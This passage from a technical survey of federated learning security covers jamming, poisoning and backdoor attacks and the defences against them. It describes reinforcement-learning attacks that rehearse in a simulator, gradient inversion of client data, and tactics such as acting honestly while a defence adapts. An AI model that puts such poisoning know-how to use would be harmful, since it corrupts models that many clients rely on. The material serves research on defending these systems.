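where $\tilde\mu_i$ is the channel's success rate so far, $D_i$ is the number of times the server has tried it, and $t-\tau$ is the number of rounds since the records began. The server uses the channels with the highest scores. Suppose that after 100 rounds one channel has worked in 48 of 60 attempts and another in 2 of 4. Their scores are 1.14 and 1.81, so the server prefers the second, because it has barely tested it. If a channel's recent results differ too much from its earlier ones to be chance, the server erases all the records and starts again.

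The second algorithm is for an adversary that can switch channels between good and bad without any statistical pattern. The server keeps a weight for every possible combination of channels, picks one at random, with higher-weighted combinations more likely, and increases the weight of combinations that work. The number of combinations grows very fast, from 15 when choosing 4 channels from 6 to about 30 million when choosing 20 from 30. Li and colleagues therefore tested this algorithm with only 4 clients and 6 channels, whereas they tested the first with 20 clients and 30 channels.

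| Channels | Final accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Final accuracy, CIFAR-100 | Rounds until stable | Rounds with random channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt changes, first algorithm | about 55% | about 39% | 100 | 150 |
| No pattern, second algorithm | about 58% | about 38% | 75 | 100 |

Both algorithms sped up training by a quarter to a third, but the evidence that they would resist a determined jammer is weak. The adversary in the second case fixes its whole sequence in advance, so it cannot follow the server from channel to channel. The proof that the server approaches the best possible choices requires about 250,000 rounds with 15 combinations, but training finished in 75. Li and colleagues also assumed that every downlink transmission succeeds, although blocking the downlink did the most damage in Shi and Sagduyu's simulations.

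Their method could also make poisoning easier. It gives the better channels to clients with higher priority, and a client's priority depends on its age and an estimate of its contribution. Part of that estimate is one minus the cosine of the angle between the client's update and everyone else's, so this part is highest when the update points the opposite way. The server also uses the estimate to weight the updates when it combines them. This helps honest clients with unusual data, but a malicious client that reverses its update would score well too. The experiments included no malicious clients.

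### Coping with late and missing updates

An asynchronous server combines whatever updates have arrived by a deadline, or changes the model after each update, so it doesn't have to wait for jammed clients. In the analysis by Li and colleagues, the upper bound on the final model's error has one term that grows with the square of the clients' average age and another that grows with the square of the share of updates that fail to arrive. The second term is therefore 25 times as large when half the updates fail as when a tenth fail.

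Asynchronous training lets outdated updates into the model, as Shuvo and colleagues saw on their 5G network. The server can exclude a client whose update started from an old global model, or count its update less. In the earlier single-weight example, the right answer was 1.2, but the shared weight settled at 1.71 when a jammer blocked the tenth client's downlink. If the server excludes that client, the weight settles at 1.0, which is closer to 1.2 but leaves out the client's data.

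If the server instead counts the outdated update at a fifth of its normal weight, the result is exactly 1.2. This works because the other clients move only a fifth of the way towards their preferred value in each round, while the cut-off client has moved all the way to its own. A real server wouldn't know the right weight, and no weight can help when an uplink stays blocked, because the server then receives no update from that client.

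Redundancy can replace some missing updates. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues mention coded computation, in which clients do overlapping work so that the server can reconstruct what it did not receive. Suppose the training data have three parts with gradients $g_1$, $g_2$ and $g_3$, and three clients send

$$\tfrac12 g_1+g_2,\qquad g_2-g_3,\qquad \tfrac12 g_1+g_3$$

Any two of these messages are enough to calculate $g_1+g_2+g_3$. If the second is missing, for example, the server adds the other two. But every part of the data has to be on two clients, which conflicts with the purpose of federated learning unless the clients disguise what they share. The code also fails if the jammer blocks two clients.

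The same survey mentions fallback channels that bypass a jammed link. A device has to recognise jamming to know when to switch to one, and some systems use federated learning to detect it. *On-Device Multimodal Federated Learning for Efficient Jamming Detection* (Panitsas, Ofeidis and Tassiulas, 2025) presents FedJam, which trains a shared jamming detector on 16 devices connected by wi-fi or 5G. FedJam combines images of radio activity with measurements of network performance, and was up to 15% more accurate than detectors that used only one of the two. It detects jamming but does not protect the training of other models from it. In *Scheduling and Securing Asynchronous Federated Learning Through Cooperative Jamming* (2026), jamming means friendly interference that secures the clients' transmissions.

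### When the attacker both jams and poisons

Asynchronous training continues when updates are missing, but it can weaken defences against poisoning. A server that changes the model after every update has no other updates from the same moment to compare each one with. A jammer can still mislead a server that waits for a group of updates by deciding which ones arrive.

Suppose 4 of 20 clients are malicious. If they block $b$ of the 16 honest clients, they send $4/(20-b)$ of the updates that arrive. The last column of the table gives the magnification above which a sign-reversal attack makes plain averaging move the model in the opposite direction to the honest updates.

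| Honest clients blocked | Updates that arrive | Malicious share | Magnification needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20% | 4 |
| 8 | 12 | 33% | 2 |
| 12 | 8 | 50% | 1 |

When jamming blocks 12 honest clients, the malicious updates no longer need to be larger than honest ones, so clipping large updates won't stop them. The median no longer protects against them either, because honest clients are no longer a majority. Krum's original guarantee already fails when ten honest clients are blocked, because it needs more than ten updates to withstand four malicious ones.

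An attacker who knows what the honest clients will send needs less jamming to do damage. In the earlier example with ten clients, the median was 1.0 even when the attacker sent 0.8. If the attacker also blocks the three highest honest values, the median of the remaining seven falls to 0.9.

In *Coordinated Jamming and Poisoning Attack Detection and Mitigation in Wireless Federated Learning*, Barkatsa, Diamanti and colleagues (2025) defend against malicious clients that jam honest clients' transmissions to the server while sending poisoned updates of their own. The defence alternates between two mechanisms, one for each attack.

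The server counters poisoning by weighting each update by a contribution index inspired by the Shapley value, a way of dividing the result of joint work among the participants. A client's Shapley value is the average change it makes when it joins the group, taken over every possible joining order. Suppose a model is 50% accurate before training. Honest clients A and B would each raise it to 80% alone and to 90% together, while malicious client C has no effect alone but lowers the accuracy of any group it joins by 10 points. C joins first in two of the six possible orders and changes nothing. In the other four it lowers accuracy by 10 points, so its Shapley value is −40/6, or about −6.7 points. A and B each get about 18.3, and the three values add up to 30 points, the total improvement from 50% to 80% when all three take part.

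The exact calculation requires the result for every possible group of clients, and 20 clients can form more than a million groups. The index of Barkatsa and colleagues takes polynomial time, so the work grows far more slowly with the number of clients.

To withstand jamming, each client chooses how much power to transmit with. More power helps its update get through but interferes with other clients' updates. Barkatsa and colleagues treat this as a Bayesian game, in which each client knows how likely the others are to be malicious but not which ones are. Each client tries to deliver its update quickly and with little power.

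A simplified example with one other client shows how that probability can affect the choice of transmission power. Suppose the server needs a signal-to-interference-and-noise ratio of at least 5, the noise is 1, and the other client causes interference of 1 if it is honest and 4 if it is malicious. A signal of power 10 gets through only if the other client is honest, while one of power 25 gets through either way. The client's payoff is 30 for a delivered update, minus 1 for each unit of power used. If the other client has a 30% chance of being malicious, the weaker signal has an expected payoff of 0.7 × 30 − 10 = 11, compared with 30 − 25 = 5 for the stronger one. If the chance is 60%, the weaker signal's expected payoff falls to 2, so the stronger signal is better. In the full game, the other client also adjusts its power.

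Barkatsa and colleagues report that, in simulations, each mechanism worked on its own and the two together mitigated both attacks, while balancing accuracy, time and energy well compared with existing methods. Their game assumes that malicious clients also want to deliver their updates quickly and save power. An attacker with a separate jammer on mains electricity has no reason to save power, and could keep jamming at a power that battery-powered clients can't match.

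## How do attackers and servers use reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning can help attackers choose harmful updates and servers decide how to combine the updates they receive, as well as helping devices avoid jamming. It suits these problems because it accounts for an action's later consequences as well as its immediate ones. A harmful update does little lasting damage if honest clients' updates undo it in the next round, and a server that trusts the wrong client may not notice until many rounds later.

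### An attack that practises in a simulator

*Learning to Attack Federated Learning* (Li, Sun and Zheng, 2022) describes malicious clients that, while the real training is running, build a simulation of the training system, learn from it how to do the most damage, and then attack the real system. *Coordinated Attacks Against Federated Learning* (Shen, Li and Zheng, 2021) proposed an earlier version of this attack.

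The attackers know the server's aggregation rule and learning rate, the number of clients, the share of clients the server picks in each round and the planned number of rounds. They don't know the honest clients' data or updates. To simulate those clients, they need data that resemble everyone's data combined.

At first, the malicious clients only compare the global models they receive, to estimate the average gradient for each weight. Suppose one weight fell from 5.0 to 4.7 over three rounds, and the learning rate is 0.01. The average gradient for that weight was then 0.3 / (0.01 × 3) = 10. Next, the attackers start with random images and labels and adjust them until the gradient computed from them points in the same direction as the estimated one. This technique, gradient inversion, gives noisy images that resemble real training data. The attackers remove the noise with a small network,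 which they train on their own images with artificial noise added.

In the simulator, imaginary honest clients train on these images and the attackers' own data, and an imaginary server applies the known aggregation rule. The state is the current global model and the set of malicious clients that the server has picked. The action is the updates that those clients send. The reward is the change in the loss $f$ between one attack and the next. Over $H$ attacks, the rewards add up to

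$$\sum_{\tau=0}^{H-1}\big[f(\theta_{\tau+1})-f(\theta_\tau)\big]=f(\theta_H)-f(\theta_0)$$

where $\theta_\tau$ is the global model just before attack number $\tau$, counting from zero. The policy with the highest total reward therefore leaves the final model with the highest loss. Suppose one update raises the loss by 3, but honest training removes 2.5 of that before the next attack. Another update raises the loss by only 1, and honest training removes none of it. The first update earns a reward of 0.5 and the second earns 1, so the policy learns to prefer the smaller but more lasting damage.

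A neural network has too many weights for an agent to choose each one. Li, Sun and Zheng therefore shorten the state to the weights of the last hidden layer and the number of malicious clients picked. They also reduce the action to three numbers, which control a search for a harmful model. The search starts at the current global model $\theta_t$ and takes $E$ steps that increase

$$L(\theta)=(1-\lambda)\,F(\theta)+\lambda\cos(\theta_t-\theta,\;g)$$

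Here $F$ is the estimated loss and $g$ is the estimated honest gradient. The first term favours damage, and the second favours similarity in direction to the honest updates. If the search ends at $\theta'$, each malicious client sends $\gamma(\theta_t-\theta')$. The policy chooses $\lambda$, $E$ and $\gamma$, which control how closely the update follows the honest direction, how long the search lasts and how large the update is. Reinforcement learning thus tunes a hand-designed attack to each round. A real server often waits one to ten minutes for its clients, so the attackers have time to simulate many rounds during each real one.

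In their main tests, Li, Sun and Zheng trained a digit-recognition network for 1,000 rounds with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. The server picked ten clients in each round. The attackers shared 200 real images, gathered information for 100 rounds before attacking, and kept improving their policy until round 400. Under Krum, accuracy quickly fell to about 10%, the level of guessing. Under a median with norm clipping, it fell to around 50% on average. Inner product manipulation and the attack of Fang and colleagues did less damage, even though both could use the honest clients' updates.

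The learned attack seems to do more damage largely because it looks further ahead. In one test, the server happened to pick five malicious clients around round 200, and accuracy dropped sharply under every attack. It soon recovered under the older attacks but stayed low under the learned one. Each round includes ten clients, of which two are malicious on average, but at least five are malicious in about one round in 40.

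The learned attack still worked with 8 malicious clients out of 100, but not with 7. The two older attacks did little even with 10. A share of 8% is far above the 0.01% that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for model poisoning on phones, so the attack is more relevant to smaller systems. The damage done by the learned policies varied widely between random seeds at two of the three degrees of non-IID data tested, though the worst learned policy still did more damage than the best of the other attacks.

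Preventing gradient inversion would not be enough to stop the attack. In a test where the attackers practised only on their own data, the model's accuracy fell sharply and then recovered to at most 20%. When they also used reconstructed images, accuracy was less than 10%.

Li, Sun and Zheng also prove that the gap between the damage done by a policy learned in an inaccurate simulator and by the best possible policy is at most proportional to $\delta$, an upper limit on the distance between the estimated data and any honest client's data. If clients hold different data, $\delta$ cannot be zero, even when the attackers estimate the overall mixture perfectly. The proof assumes a bowl-shaped loss and a server that takes a plain average of all clients in every round, so it doesn't cover the neural networks and robust rules in the experiments.

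Later work extended the approach. *Learning to Backdoor Federated Learning* (2023) trains a backdoor attack in a simulator and reports that existing defences are insufficient against it. *A Meta-Reinforcement Learning-Based Poisoning Attack Framework Against Federated Learning* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses meta-reinforcement learning, which trains a policy to adapt quickly to new situations.

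The attackers practise against a copy of the server, so Li, Sun and Zheng suggest that during training the server could change its aggregation rule or the share of clients it picks. Three later defences use reinforcement learning to adjust the aggregation from round to round.

### Comparing a client with its own past

*Defending Against Sophisticated Poisoning Attacks with RL-based Aggregation in Federated Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses gradient inversion for defence. Its method, AdaAggRL, assumes that an honest client trains on much the same data every round, so the images reconstructed from its updates should stay similar. A malicious client crafts its updates for other purposes, so the images reconstructed from them tend to change erratically. Wang and colleagues observed this pattern under four attacks on digit recognition, and a similar one in a test on classifying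 film reviews.

For each update, the server reconstructs 16 images and uses an already trained network to turn them into lists of features. It then measures the distance $d$ between two sets of features and converts it to a similarity:

$$S=2\cos\!\left(\tanh\frac d2\right)-1$$

Identical sets have a similarity of 1. A distance of 1 gives 0.79, and a distance of 3 gives 0.24.

The **state** contains four numbers for each client. Three measure similarity: between the client's current and past data, between its current data and the average of all participating clients, and between its past data and that average. The fourth measures how well the reconstructed images reproduce the client's update, which indicates how much the server can rely on the other three.

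The **action** consists of four weights that add up to 1 and a threshold between 0 and 1. The server uses the weights to combine each client's four numbers into a score, then excludes clients whose score is no higher than the threshold times the best score. Suppose the weights are 0.1 for the quality of reconstruction, 0.5 for the similarity between current and past data, and 0.2 for each of the other two, and the threshold is 0.6. Leaving out a rescaling step, an honest client with the values 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8 scores 0.86, and a malicious client with 0.8, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 scores 0.36. The server excludes the malicious client because its score is below 0.6 × 0.86 ≈ 0.52.

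The server also keeps a count for each client, adding one when it excludes the client and subtracting one when it accepts the client. It divides an accepted client's weight by $\lambda^h$, where $h$ is the count and $\lambda$ sets the severity of the penalty. For example, suppose $\lambda=2$ and a client's count is 3 after three exclusions in a row. When the server next accepts the client, the count falls to 2 and the server divides the client's weight by 4.

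The **reward** is the fall in the global model's loss from one round to the next. This loss is an average over all clients' private data, so a real server cannot measure it. The server has to either learn its policy in a simulation or estimate the loss from other data.

Wang and colleagues tested the method with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and a server that picked ten clients in each of 500 rounds. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10. Explicit boosting is an attack that magnifies an update trained to cause a particular mistake.

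| Rule | Explicit boosting | Inner product manipulation | Fang and colleagues | Learned attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 72.4% | 70.3% | 72.8% | 9.0% |
| Median | 44.8% | 73.1% | 10.2% | 9.0% |
| Median with norm clipping | 70.9% | 73.6% | 60.5% | 11.5% |
| Norm clipping | 10.0% | 65.9% | 13.9% | 8.5% |
| FLTrust | 57.9% | 67.1% | 73.1% | 64.5% |
| AdaAggRL | 74.5% | 75.0% | 75.8% | 75.3% |

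AdaAggRL did best against all four attacks, with the largest margin against the learned one. The only other defence that kept the model useful against the learned attack was FLTrust, which compares updates with one trained on root data. On digit data, making the data more non-IID lowered FLTrust's accuracy under that attack from 73.0% to 43.8%, but AdaAggRL's only from 96.6% to 95.6%.

The comparison is less precise than it looks in the table. Every figure in the last column except AdaAggRL's is a multiple of half a percentage point, so Wang and colleagues may have measured them on a small sample, perhaps 200 images. The standard error for FLTrust would then be about 3 points. The lead of 10.8 points is probably too large to be sampling error, but the gaps among the defences near 10% mean little.

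Under the learned attack, Krum kept 68.8% accuracy on IID digits, whereas Li, Sun and Zheng had found in their original experiments that accuracy fell to about 10%. The two groups used different learning rates and numbers of rounds, and the attack's success may depend on such settings.

AdaAggRL and FLTrust both withstood up to 90% malicious clients under explicit boosting and the attack of Fang and colleagues. This is surprising for AdaAggRL, because it compares clients with an average that comes mostly from attackers at that share. It probably then relies more on how stable each client's own data is between rounds. But stability alone is not enough, because malicious data under explicit boosting can look abnormal in the same way every round. The defence also did worse when Wang and colleagues removed the comparisons with the average.

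The method can estimate a client's stability only after the client has taken part several times. In the tests, each client took part about 50 times, but a phone in a large system may take part once or never. An honest client whose data change, such as a keyboard user who starts writing in another language, could also look malicious. Data change constantly when the clients themselves train reinforcement learning policies, because each new policy leads to new experiences. *Securing Autonomous Vehicle Systems via Twin-Aware Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that existing robust aggregation rules perform poorly in such systems because attackers can exploit the continuous learning.

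AdaAggRL also adds computing time. A round took 21.4% longer on digits and 50.1% longer on CIFAR-10 than the average for the other five defences. That average includes Krum, which was slower than AdaAggRL. On CIFAR-10, a round took 7.2 seconds with AdaAggRL and 3.6 seconds with FLTrust.

Reconstructing clients' data conflicts with the purpose of federated learning. In an appendix to the 2024 preprint of the same work, Wang and colleagues argue that 30 adjustment steps are too few to reveal recognisable details. But the server chooses the number of steps, and nothing in the method stops it from running more. The defence may need fewer than 30, since in one test on digits, 10 steps gave 95.5% accuracy, compared with 96.4% for 30. AdaAggRL also needs every client's individual update, so it can't work with secure aggregation.

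According to the appendix, the researchers trained the attack and the defence in turn. The attack first learned to beat other defences, and the server then learned to resist it. The attack next adapted to that server, and the server adapted last, before the final test. An attack tailored to AdaAggRL would craft harmful updates while keeping the reconstructed data stable, but Wang and colleagues leave this to future work.

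### Keeping a belief about each client

Palit (2025), in *Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks*, starts from the fact that a server never learns for certain which clients are honest and can only update its beliefs as it collects evidence over many rounds.

The server uses three signals from each client's model: the angle between it and the global model, how far its length is from the median, and how it changes accuracy on a small validation set. The server uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that the client is malicious based on these signals. Suppose the server estimates a 20% chance that a client is malicious, then receives a signal that is three times as likely from a malicious client as from an honest one. The odds rise from 0.25 to 0.75, so the probability becomes 43%. A second such signal would raise it to 69%.

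The state consists of the signals and beliefs for all clients. The action is to increase, reduce or hold a client's trust score, which multiplies the client's weight in the average. The reward adds model accuracy and correct penalties for malicious clients, and subtracts unnecessary penalties for honest clients and the backdoor's attack success rate. The server learns the value of each action with a deep Q-network, the neural-network form of the Q-learning described earlier.

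Trust scores change gradually according to the rule

$$T_{t+1}=T_t\,(1-0.3A+0.2C)$$

where $A$ measures how abnormal the client's update is and $C$ how much it contributes. A client with $A=0.8$ and $C=0.1$ keeps 78% of its trust after one round and 29% after five such rounds.

Palit trained a small network on CIFAR-10 for 50 rounds, with five of ten clients taking part in each round. A fifth of the participants tried to plant a backdoor. The table shows results, averaged over five runs, for the deep Q-network and three other ways of choosing the actions.

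| Method | Accuracy | Attack success rate | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-network | 61.5% | 41.4% | 0.53 |
| Linear Q-learning | 16.0% | 30.4% | 0.57 |
| Policy gradient | 15.9% | 26.9% | 0.51 |
| Random actions | 16.3% | 36.1% | 0.51 |

The last column measures detection as the probability that the server rates a random malicious client as more suspicious than a random honest one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The deep Q-network scored 0.53, which means it barely distinguished malicious clients from honest ones, and the backdoor worked on two in five inputs.

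The gap in accuracy is large, but the table includes neither plain averaging nor any robust aggregation rule. Backdoors usually leave ordinary accuracy almost unchanged, so an accuracy of 16% suggests that the other three methods did more damage than the attack, possibly because Palit's averaging formula does not divide by the total trust. If all trust scores fall to 0.5, the server halves every weight of the model. The deep Q-network may have succeeded mainly by avoiding this shrinkage.

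Detection got worse as training went on. In a separate test with the same settings, the ROC-AUC was 0.73 in the first round and 0.50 in the last, while the attack success rate changed as follows:

| Round | 1 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 1.1% | 20.4% | 18.7% | 26.1% | 38.6% | 42.9% |

The backdoor might have been stronger after a longer test. The set-up assigned the malicious role again in each round, and if the role moved between clients, evidence from earlier rounds could have pointed to the wrong clients.

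The attack success rate averaged 61% when clients' data differed most and 44% when it differed least. Removing signals had less effect. The success rate was 42.8% with all three signals, 45.4% without the validation set and 47.0% with only the angle, but results within each group varied by about 4 to 6 points. Palit removed signals to imitate secure aggregation, but even the angle requires access to the client's own model, which secure aggregation would hide.

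Another problem is that the reward requires the server to know which clients are malicious and how often the backdoor works. An experimenter knows this in a simulation, but a real server does not. Palit lists the use of a simulator among the limitations, along with the single dataset, the small network and the limited number of runs.

### Preparing for an attacker that responds

In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a choice, and a follower sees that choice and picks the best reply. *Meta Stackelberg Game* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) treats the server as the leader and the attacker as the follower. Suppose the server can clip updates strictly or loosely, and the attacker can use a mild or a strong attack. The table gives the model's accuracy in each case.

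| | Mild attack | Strong attack |
|---|---|---|
| Strict clipping | 68% | 65% |
| Loose clipping | 75% | 30% |

The server should clip strictly, because an attacker who sees loose clipping will choose the strong attack. Loose clipping would be better if the attack stayed mild.

In the full game, the server also doesn't know the attacker's type, meaning its goal, method and settings. Pan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A First Order Meta Stackelberg Method for Robust Federated Learning*, an earlier version of the same work, want a policy that adapts to the attacker the server meets. They object to using the single policy that works best on average over all likely types, because it ignores what the attacker's behaviour reveals during training.

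Suppose the best clipping limit is 2 against one type and 10 against another. A fixed compromise would stay at 6. An adaptive server could start at 6 and halve the remaining distance with each adjustment, which would bring it within 0.5 of the right limit after three adjustments. Meta-learning looks for a starting policy from which a few such adjustments work well:

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb E_{\xi,\tau}\Big[J_D\big(\theta+\eta\,\hat\nabla J_D(\tau),\;\phi^*_\xi,\;\xi\big)\Big]$$

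Here $\theta$ is the server's starting policy, $\xi$ is the attacker's type and $\tau$ is a record of training under attack. $J_D$ is the server's expected total reward, and $\hat\nabla J_D(\tau)$ is the direction of improvement estimated from the record. The server adjusts its policy by a step of size $\eta$ in that direction. The attacker's policy $\phi^*_\xi$ is the best reply to the adjusted policy, so the server prepares for an attacker that anticipates the adjustment.

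The state is the last two hidden layers of the global model. The action sets three parameters of existing defences: the limit for norm clipping, the share of extreme values that a trimmed mean drops, and a setting for the clean-up of the finished model. To disable backdoors, the clean-up either limits the outputs of neurons or removes some neurons. The reward is the negative of the model's loss after this clean-up. The server works out the clean-up in every round to calculate the reward, but applies it only to the copy it gives out at the end or to a departing client, so the clean-up doesn't disturb training.

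#### Practice and adaptation

Before the real training, the server learns its policy in a simulation. In the experiments, it started with 100 images for digits or 200 for CIFAR-10, and used generative models to produce many more. It then simulated ten clients, although the real system had 100. It learned over 100 iterations, each against ten sampled attacks. The server continued to adjust its policy during the first 50 rounds of real training on digits, or the first 100 on CIFAR-10.

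The generated images were good enough for choosing the defence's settings, but too poor to train a good model directly. A CIFAR-10 model trained on them reached only 20–30% accuracy. The defence needed both practice and adaptation, and accuracy fell as low as 30–60% when Li, Li and colleagues left out either one.

#### What the convergence proof covers

Li, Li and colleagues prove that their algorithm reaches an approximate first-order equilibrium, a point at which neither side can gain more than a small amount by changing its policy slightly. The server needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ policy updates to get within an error of $\varepsilon$, and each update needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^4$ simulated samples. Halving the error therefore takes about 4 × 16 = 64 times as many samples.

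The proof assumes that whatever helps one side hurts the other. This holds for an attacker who wants to damage the model in general, but not for a backdoor attacker, who also wants the model to stay accurate on ordinary inputs.

The proof also requires the rewards to change smoothly with the policies and to satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which means that the gradient can be small only when a policy is close to the best one. Li, Li and colleagues acknowledge that this condition has no theoretical justification here, but point to experimental support from earlier work on meta-reinforcement learning.

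The proof covers an algorithm that needs second derivatives, which take a lot of computation to estimate. The experiments used Reptile, a simpler algorithm that leaves them out. Even if the proof applied to Reptile, it would cover only the simulated game, and a point where small changes don't help can still be a poor defence.

Another result limits how much worse the defence can do against an attack it has not practised against. The limit depends on how far the new attack is from the known ones, measured by comparing the probabilities of whole training histories under each attack. Two attacks that differ slightly in every round could be almost as far apart as possible after hundreds of rounds, in which case the limit would guarantee almost nothing.

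#### Results against backdoors

Li, Li and colleagues tested two versions. They trained the simpler one, meta-RL, against attacks that don't respond to the defence. On CIFAR-10, they trained it with no attack and with four attacks: inner product manipulation, the attack of Fang and colleagues, an ordinary backdoor, and a distributed backdoor, whose trigger the attackers split among several clients. The table gives average attack success rates over 500 rounds. Neuron clipping is the kind of clean-up that limits neurons' outputs.

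| Attack | Plain averaging | FLTrust | Median with norm clipping | FLTrust with neuron clipping | Meta-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary backdoor | 100% | 100% | 53% | 11% | 1% |
| Distributed backdoor | 78% | 80% | 63% | 99% | 28% |
| Ordinary backdoor and inner product manipulation | 82% | 100% | 58% | 3% | under 1% |
| Distributed backdoor and attack of Fang and colleagues | 18% | 76% | 63% | 84% | 21% |

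Meta-RL kept ordinary accuracy between 67% and 71% in all four cases. Plain averaging had a low attack success rate in the last row only because the other attack had reduced the model's accuracy to 11%. FLTrust with neuron clipping stopped the ordinary backdoor but failed against the distributed one, so a combination of defences tuned for one attack can fail against another.

These results are encouraging, but meta-RL was trained against every attack in the table. The figures also come from runs with fixed random seeds and have no measure of variation.

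The full version, meta-SG, is trained against learned attacks that respond to the server's policy. Some are versions of the attack by Li, Sun and Zheng, and others plant backdoors. In tests against the learned attack meant to cause general damage, meta-SG adapted quickly, while meta-RL adapted slowly on digits and failed on CIFAR-10. Meta-SG had not been trained against the attack by Fang and colleagues, but it did almost as well against it as a version that had.

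The results for backdoors on digits were mixed. The table compares meta-SG with Krum and with CRFL, which clips the model and adds noise.

| Attack on digits | Krum | CRFL | Meta-SG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary backdoor | 83% | 43% | 1% |
| Distributed backdoor | 44% | 22% | 23% |
| Learned backdoor | 99% | 90% | 21% |

Meta-SG did far better against the learned backdoor, but CRFL did just as well against the distributed one.

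How well meta-SG works depends heavily on what the server knows. On CIFAR-10, it could remove a learned backdoor when the server knew the trigger and the attacker's chosen label and had practised with the clients' real data. Li, Li and colleagues regard this as an upper limit that may not be practical. When the server knew the label but not the trigger, it practised with artificial triggers designed to be as harmful as possible, but the attack success rate was still nearly 50% at the end. When it knew the trigger but not the label, the defence was unstable because it sometimes guarded against the wrong label.

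A middle version tries to recover the missing information during the real training. It reconstructs clients' data by gradient inversion and searches the global model for a pattern that behaves like a trigger. This reduced the backdoor's effect by nearly 70%. But it raises the same privacy problem as AdaAggRL, and its gradient inversion uses 10,000 steps instead of 30. Li, Li and colleagues blur the reconstructed images to protect clients, but clients must again trust the server to do this.

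### From the simulator to the real system

A policy learned in simulation may rely on patterns that the real system lacks. Suppose the server trains with ten simulated clients, two of them malicious, all of whom take part in every round. It may learn to drop the two highest and two lowest values of each weight, since that always removes both attackers' values if they are extreme. Now suppose the real system has 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and the server picks ten at random each round. The malicious share is still 20%, but three or more of the ten will be malicious in about a third of the rounds. In those rounds, the server will keep at least one extreme value if all the attackers push in the same direction.

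Adaptation during real training can correct such mistakes only if the server can tell how well its defence is working, and none of the three defences measures this directly. The rewards in AdaAggRL and Palit's method require information that a real server lacks, while meta-SG estimates its reward from generated data and simulated triggers. If the real trigger differs from the simulated ones, the estimated reward can rise while the real backdoor remains.

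The attacker faces similar difficulties but has some advantages. Its malicious clients receive the real global model whenever the server picks them, so they can check the damage on their own data. The attacker also knows its own goal, which the server has to guess. However, the attacker's simulator needs the server's aggregation rule, so practising in it would be less useful if the server kept the rule secret or varied it. Li, Sun and Zheng tested their attack only when the attacker knew the rule.

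The order in which the two sides train can also affect who wins. In the AdaAggRL experiments, the server adapted last. In the main tests of meta-SG against learned backdoors, the attacker trained against the server's starting policy before the first round, and the server then adapted during training. A real attacker could keep learning after the server stopped. It could also behave honestly during the 50 or 100 rounds in which meta-SG adjusts its policy, so that the server adapts to a system that isn't under attack. This would require little change to the learned attack, which already waits 100 rounds to gather information.

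## How does a blockchain help to keep poisoned updates out?

The defences described so far mostly rely on a server that applies its rules correctly. If an attacker hacks the server or bribes its operator, every client receives whatever model the attacker wants. Blockchain-based systems split the server's work among many participants, who test the updates, vote on them and keep a shared record of the results. Many of these systems also penalise clients for bad updates.

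### One round on a blockchain

The designs differ in detail, but a round usually goes as follows:

1. Whoever wants the model publishes the task and locks the payment in a smart contract. Clients may have to lock up a deposit too.
2. The selected clients train on their own data. Each uploads its update to a file-sharing network and records only the update's hash, a short digital fingerprint, on the ledger.
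3. Validators download the updates and recalculate the hashes, to check that these are the files the clients recorded. They then test the updates for poisoning.
4. The validators vote to accept or reject, and the ledger records their votes.
5. A smart contract averages the accepted updates and records the hash of the new global model. It pays the clients whose updates passed, and takes the deposits or lowers the reputations of the others.

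*Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* (Bouchiha and Blanc, 2026) describes a system called R2CFL that follows most of these steps. A network of computers outside the blockchain, known as oracles, filters and averages the updates and sends the results back to the blockchain.

A simplified hash function shows why old records are hard to change. Suppose a block's hash is the number stored in it plus three times the previous block's hash, keeping only the last two digits. If the first two blocks store 40 and 25, their hashes are 40 and 45. If someone later changes the stored 40 to 41, the hashes become 41 and 48, which no longer match the copies everyone else keeps. Real hash functions also make it practically impossible to find different data with the same hash.

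In *PoCQ* (2026), each block contains the votes, the list of accepted clients and the clients' commitments to their updates, but no model weights. Clients make these commitments before revealing their updates, so an attacker cannot wait to see the honest updates before crafting its own. It can still estimate them from its own clients' training.

### What the ledger supplies and what the test supplies

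The ledger keeps a record that nobody can alter unnoticed, removes the need for a single trusted server, and allows automatic payments and penalties. These features do not detect poisoning, as the earlier example shows, where nine honest clients send values around 1 and an attacker sends −19. The ledger can show that the tenth client sent −19 and that nobody changed it on the way, but only the validators' test can show that the value is harmful.

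Voting can make a test more accurate if the validators make different mistakes. If five validators each judge an update correctly 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. If all five run the same test on the same data, they make the same mistakes, and the majority is right only 80% of the time. Voting then protects against dishonest validators but does not improve detection.

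To measure what a blockchain adds, an experiment would have to run the same test of updates on a blockchain and on an ordinary server. None of the experiments below does so. Three compare a blockchain system with plain averaging, which doesn't test updates. The others compare blockchain systems with each other or with other filters, or include no competing defence.

### An early voting system

*Robust Blockchained Federated Learning with Model Validation and Proof-of-Stake Inspired Consensus* (Chen, Asif and colleagues, 2021) describes VBFL, a system in which devices switch between training, validating and writing blocks. The experiments divided the MNIST digits randomly among 20 devices. In each round, 12 devices trained, 5 validated and 3 wrote blocks. Three of the 20 devices were malicious and added random noise to their updates.

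In the system built by Chen and colleagues, each validator trains the global model once on its own data and compares the result with the update. The validator votes against an update that is more than 8 percentage points less accurate than its own model. If its own model reaches 90%, for example, it votes for an update with 85% accuracy and against one with 80%. The system uses an update if at least half of the votes are in its favour, and bans a device whose updates fail six rounds in a row. Validators originally compared each update with the last global model and rejected it if it was much less accurate. This failed because honest training also caused a sharp drop in accuracy, since one client's model is usually worse than the average of many.

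With this test, accuracy reached 87%, 7.4 times that of plain averaging, which did little better than guessing under the same attack. VBFL was still about 10 percentage points less accurate than training without attackers. Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to the loss of the malicious devices' data, but the other 17 devices held 85% of the images, so this is unlikely to explain all of it. The validators may also have rejected honest updates or accepted noisy ones.

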